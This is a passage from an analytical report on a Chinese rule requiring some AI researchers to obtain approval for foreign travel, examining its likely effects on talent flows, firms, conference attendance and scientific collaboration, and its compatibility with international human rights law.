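The case for the rule depends on how much more some researchers matter than others. DeepSeek's core group has 31 members. If five of them left together, national statistics would barely change, but the company might be set back by months. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, only ten went to Chinese institutions, but one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded the company that now makes the world's best open model. His example gives Chinese officials reason to worry about a single departure, even if the overall departure rate is low.

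Lee describes a similar danger for the United States. When researchers leave, she says, they take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth pursuing. She thinks a shrinking supply of new students could eventually harm the United States more than the departures. China doesn't have a shortage of new students, having awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, according to 凤凰网, compared with 500,000 in the United States. It can therefore replace most of the engineers who leave, though it can't quickly replace those with experience of the largest training runs.

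Both views could be right about different people. Travel approval might be worthwhile for a few dozen engineers whose loss would set a company back, but the case weakens as officials add names, because each new person is likely to be easier to replace. Officials plan to lengthen the list, according to the September report, so they may disagree, or they may care about something other than replacement, such as arrests abroad. A longer list would also be harder to hide from the 4,500 researchers abroad, who might reasonably ask whether they could leave again if they came home.

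## Effects on researchers, firms and scientific exchange

Six months after Bloomberg's report in May, there is little evidence that the approval rule has had the effects commentators predicted at the time. They expected it to push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier, discourage researchers abroad from returning, make business harder for Chinese AI companies and reduce scientific contact. No news report seems to have identified a trip that officials refused or delayed under the rule, and many Chinese companies attended a major AI conference in July.

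### Leaving before the list

According to InternetUA, Bloomberg suggested in September that specialists with global ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers. The German technology site heise had made much the same prediction in *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, adding that some might leave to avoid the kind of intervention Manus faced.

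A researcher doesn't need approval to travel until an agency decides that she is important, and there is no known way to get off the list afterwards. An engineer who might want to work in London at 35 therefore has a reason to move at 25, before any agency has heard of her. Waiting longer is risky because she doesn't know which result or promotion will attract an agency's attention.

A researcher who emigrated would give up a lot. Foreign laboratories most value experience with large training runs, and in China she can get it only at the companies that officials watch most closely. She would also need a visa and a foreign employer. If she puts her chance of ever being listed under the rule at one in fifty, the rule alone is a poor reason to emigrate. It is more likely to sway people who were already undecided about leaving.

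China would also lose less know-how from early departures than from later ones, since someone who leaves at 25 has talent but knows few secrets. Officials may consider that loss acceptable.

The data can't yet show whether people are leaving earlier, because the Carnegie and Economist counts of where researchers work stop at the 2025 conference, before the rule. Future counts will also reflect American visa policy and the appeal of jobs in China. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer science professor at a leading American public university said it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. That article appeared in April, a month before Bloomberg's report, so something else was already keeping young researchers at home or sending them elsewhere.

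Li, of the Singapore research institute RSIS, predicts almost the opposite in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders because they have the networks and money, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs become less mobile. This is plausible as the combined effect of visas, export controls and security reviews, but the approval rule itself restricts the elite rather than students.

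Ordinary citizens reacted in advance to Order 841. Xin Rui, a Beijing resident, said many of her colleagues were discussing whether to apply for new passports before September 15, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*. Maya Wang, who works at an immigration agency in the city, reported a jump in enquiries about New Zealand and told clients "the earlier the better". But New Zealand had recently expanded its visa for wealthy investors, which would have attracted enquiries anyway. People also remembered how hard it had been to leave China during the pandemic, and the government was discouraging trips to Japan during a diplomatic dispute. The Global Times replied in an August editorial that the regulation only refined existing rules, for instance by improving warnings about kidnapping and fraud abroad. None of the people in these accounts is known to work in AI. The accounts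 show that an expected restriction can make people hurry, but not that AI engineers are doing so.

### Coming home

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told the Australian Computer Society after the May report that China had done a "very good job" of bringing AI researchers home, but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys." Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, gives a similar warning in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. He cites Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, scientists who returned after 1949 and faced persecution in the Cultural Revolution.

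The rule makes it riskier to try out a job in China. Without it, a researcher at Google could join a Beijing startup for two years and go back to California if she didn't like it. The startup can't promise her that under the rule, because an agency decides whether she may leave and might not decide until her work has succeeded. Researchers who intend to stay in China for good have less to lose, so the rule should mostly deter people who want to keep a career in both countries. These are often the people who bring foreign contacts with them.

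Researchers were still returning to China when the rule became public. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described a growing number of returns, but it came out about a week after Bloomberg's story about the rule, so it must describe earlier decisions. Some of the prominent scientists who left American jobs for China during 2026 may have known about the rule. Most such moves are to universities, many of which have their own travel restrictions. Professors who joined those universities evidently accepted the restrictions, though a secure post and a large grant may make up for them in a way that a startup job would not.

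Some of the best-known arrivals don't help settle the question. The chemist Charles Lieber, whom an American court convicted of concealing his ties to a Chinese talent programme, is rebuilding his research in Shenzhen, as Yen notes. The rule probably doesn't cover him, because he is American. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020, long before the rule existed.

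Conditions in the United States also affect researchers' decisions. Nearly 20,000 Chinese-born scientists left the country between 2010 and 2021, at a faster rate after 2018, according to Asia Times. The figure covers all sciences, and many of these scientists would have left anyway. Chinese engineers and researchers told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that American customs officials had confiscated and searched electronic devices belonging to them or people they knew. A researcher who fears airport officials in both countries may stop travelling between them, whichever one she lives in.

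### Hiring, customers and foreign money

Chinese companies were already competing hard for AI staff. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered its AI team special stock options to keep them from leaving, and a robotics startup advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*. Bloomberg thought the travel restrictions could undercut efforts to keep engineers.

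Engineers might demand more money to accept a job that could put them on the list of staff who need approval to travel. However, an engineer who moves from Alibaba to ByteDance would probably still be important enough to be restricted, so the rule gives neither company much of an advantage over the other. It might even help both hold down pay, because an engineer who can't easily leave China can't use an offer from California to bargain for a raise.

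The companies would be at more of a disadvantage when competing for staff with employers that officials watch less. Chinese quantitative investment funds hire many of the same people, and no account of the list mentions these funds, although one of them owns DeepSeek. A young researcher who wants interesting problems, high pay and freedom to travel abroad might prefer a fund to a famous AI laboratory. There are no figures on whether anyone has made that choice.

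A company can usually serve foreign customers without sending anyone on the list. It can send a sales director to Riyadh and have the chief scientist join by video, though a ministry making a large purchase may want to meet the system's developer in person. Chinese AI companies were still setting up offices in Singapore in June (Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). Order 837's limits on technical postings and training probably constrain these offices more than the approval rule does.

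Foreign investors can fly to Hangzhou to meet a founder who can't travel, but Beijing and Washington both restrict American investment in Chinese AI. In late April the NDRC and other agencies gave Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance instructions that The Next Web describes as part of a "tightening regime on the financial side".

Founders' decisions about where to incorporate had also begun to change before the rule was public. On May 4, *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (Kam, 2026) discussed Chinese AI companies' move offshore and how the Manus order affected it. In June, *China's new Jul 1 investment rules reshape firms' overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reported that some entrepreneurs argued Order 837 only formalised the geopolitical realities they already faced. No founder appears to have publicly cited the travel rule as a reason for choosing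 where to incorporate, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has commented on its effects.

### Seoul in July, Sydney in December

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest meetings, took place in Seoul from July 6 to 11, about six weeks after Bloomberg's story. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi were platinum sponsors, and Huawei, Tencent, Meituan and Baidu sponsored it at lower levels, according to *ICML 2026现场直击*, a report from the conference by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Alibaba had more than 170 papers there and Tencent more than 50. Leiphone thought it might be the most concentrated showing of Chinese AI ever at an international conference.

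The companies sent more than recruiters and junior authors. Alibaba planned a dinner where guests could talk to the technology heads of several of its businesses. Meituan, a food delivery company that develops its own language models, sent experts from its model team. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, gave a talk and appeared at the company's stand the next day. One would expect her to be on the list, but either officials had not listed her or they let her travel to the capital of an American ally.

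The Seoul conference is evidence against a general halt to travel, but it provides little information about the people under the strictest control. Leiphone does not mention the approval rule or anyone who stayed at home. DeepSeek is not among the sponsors it lists, though a small company might not want to pay for a stand anyway. If an Alibaba researcher had been refused permission to travel, the refusal would not have been visible at the conference, because a co-author could present the paper.

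The conference also gave companies a reason to lobby for approvals. They went mainly to hire, and according to Leiphone, technical leaders now do much of the persuading in person at stands and dinners. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, was trying to persuade researchers abroad to return to China. Keeping the technical leaders at home would have made it harder to recruit other researchers.

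Attendance at NeurIPS will be harder to interpret, because the approval rule will be only one of several possible reasons if fewer Chinese researchers come. No figures exist yet, since the main site in Sydney opens on December 6, 2026, and the satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris open three days later (NeurIPS, 2026).

A dispute over American sanctions is the most obvious alternative. On March 23 the organisers published a handbook that appeared to exclude institutions in a broad US sanctions database, which includes dozens of Chinese companies. Four days later they reversed the decision and apologised, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The same day the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a large official body for scientists, stopped accepting applications to fund attendance at the conference. CAST's *Statement* (2026) also says that it will no longer count papers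 accepted there as representative achievements when researchers apply for its projects. The Wire China reported that CAST kept to this position after the apology, and that some Chinese researchers had decided not to submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect".

An Alibaba scientist missing from NeurIPS in Sydney might have been refused permission to travel, but registration limits could also explain her absence. NeurIPS guarantees one place per accepted paper, for an author whom the team nominates in advance, so her team might have nominated a colleague instead. The nominated author may not get the site they wanted, and anyone assigned to Atlanta would need an American visa.

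The best way to isolate the rule's effect would be to compare senior and junior researchers from the same companies. The sanctions dispute and visa problems affect both groups, while the list should mostly affect senior staff. If Tencent's junior authors came to Sydney in their usual numbers but its laboratory heads did not, that would be fairly good evidence of the rule's effect. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for the Seoul conference.

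Joint research between China and the United States had been declining for years before the rule began in 2026. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the two countries' collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that he now saw "very few, if any" such collaborations and that people worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. The rule can't have caused the earlier decline, but it could make a recovery harder.

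Contact inside China is also shrinking, for reasons unrelated to limits on researchers' travel abroad. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that advisers to the US Congress visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July but could not get meetings with some of China's leading technology companies. The companies' executives may have been wary of visitors who were collecting material for a report on Chinese technology.

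### Studies of scientists who could not meet

Research on other scientists suggests that lost trips reduce collaboration. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at the last minute. Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the cancellation as a natural experiment, because the storm was unrelated to the quality of participants' research. They found that the cancellation made people who had been due to attend 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant.

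Cheaper travel increases scientific collaboration. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) found that when a low-cost airline opened new routes in the United States, collaboration between scientists at the two ends of a route rose by 30% to 110%, depending on the estimate.

The First World War and the subsequent boycott of German and Austrian scientists disrupted scientific exchange much more. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists whose fields had relied on recent foreign research with those who could rely on research at home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

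These findings apply only partly to an engineer at DeepSeek. A university scientist may go to a conference to find a co-author, but the engineer writes mostly with her own colleagues and can't share unpublished methods with a competitor. If she can't travel, she is more likely to miss informal news about what other laboratories are trying than a chance to find a co-author. The war also cut scientists off from foreign journals for long periods, while a researcher in Hangzhou can read a new American paper the day it appears online. The hurricane kept everyone at home, but a company with one listed researcher can send five others, who will tell her what they heard.

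The American evidence on fear may apply better to China's rule. Yu Xie, a Princeton sociologist, and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 61% had thought about leaving the United States and 45% of those who had received federal grants now avoided applying for them. Prosecutors had charged only a tiny fraction of such scientists, so most respondents were reacting to what had happened to other people. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer the survey, and many who think about leaving never do. Still, an unpublished list could cause similar caution, because researchers who aren't on it can't be sure they aren't.

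### Why the harm may be small

The rule probably covers few people, and most Chinese AI engineers can presumably still travel to conferences abroad without approval. Officials may also approve most trips that listed people request. The Seoul conference is consistent with both possibilities.

Even a high approval rate would be only partly reassuring, because it would leave out invitations that researchers declined because the answer would have come too late, and trips they never requested because they didn't want to explain them. The effect would also depend on which trips officials refused. Refusing a few holidays would have little effect on Chinese science, but refusing trips for job interviews or fundraising might have a larger one.

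Much of the work can move online, and NeurIPS offers virtual participation, but video does not fully replace meeting in person. In *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation*, Brucks and Levav (2022) asked 602 people to work in pairs on new uses for a product, and the pairs who met by video produced fewer ideas than those who met in person. An experiment with 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company in five countries gave a similar result. The video pairs were no worse at choosing their best idea. A listed researcher in Hangzhou could therefore probably review a project well enough by video, but might be less likely to start one.

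China's domestic market also softens the effect. A talented engineer can choose between several companies that train leading models, and a Financial Times columnist argues in CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. People who don't want to leave lose little from the rule. This argument is convincing for Chinese AI as a whole, at least while the list is short, but much less so for individual researchers with family abroad.

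### The right to leave

International human rights law protects researchers' freedom to travel abroad, whether or not restricting it harms science. Under Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right legally binding on states that have ratified the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by Article 12. However, a state that signs a treaty must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

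The covenant allows governments to restrict the right if the law provides for the restriction, if it is consistent with the covenant's other rights, and if it is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained in its General Comment No. 27 (1999) that laws restricting travel should use precise criteria and must not give officials unlimited discretion. The committee also said that a restriction has to be the least intrusive way to achieve its purpose, and that the authorities should give reasons and decide quickly.

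An unpublished list almost certainly fails the requirement that the law provide for the restriction, because researchers can't look up the criteria, the agency in charge or the deadline for an answer. China could cite item 5 of Article 12 of its Exit and Entry Administration Law, but that item doesn't require anyone to ask permission and is probably too vague to meet the requirement for precise criteria.

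National security is a permitted purpose, so the government has a better argument on that ground. Yet the committee says that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, and most listed researchers probably don't hold any. An approval rule is milder than a ban, and officials could argue that they consider each trip separately. But the committee also says that the freedom to leave must not depend on a person's purpose or how long they plan to stay away, and an agency reviewing a trip would want to know both.

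The closest court decision, though not binding on China, is *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked with secrets at a Russian aerospace company, and the authorities refused him a passport for foreign travel until 2001, five years after he resigned. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his rights, partly because he could have passed on confidential information without going abroad or meeting anyone. The same objection applies to an engineer who could upload training code from her office, but it is weaker for tacit knowledge, which is harder to pass on remotely.

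The family requirement is harder to justify than the restriction on researchers. If officials keep relatives in China so that the researcher will return, they are restricting one person's rights to control another. Article 10 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which China has ratified, also protects the right of children whose parents live in different countries, and of the parents themselves, to leave any country to stay in contact. Any restriction must be prescribed by law and necessary for a purpose such as national security. A boy in Hangzhou whose mother works in Singapore would have a strong claim under Article 10 if officials refused to let him visit her.

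China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2001. Under Article 15, states recognise the benefits of international contact and cooperation in science. This is too general to give a researcher a right to attend a particular conference, but it is in tension with a rule that makes such contact depend on an official's permission.

A listed researcher cannot take a case to an international court under any of these treaties. China has not accepted the procedures that would let individuals complain to the committees that monitor the treaties. UN human rights experts can write to the Chinese government about a particular case, but the researcher or a relative would first have to tell them about it.
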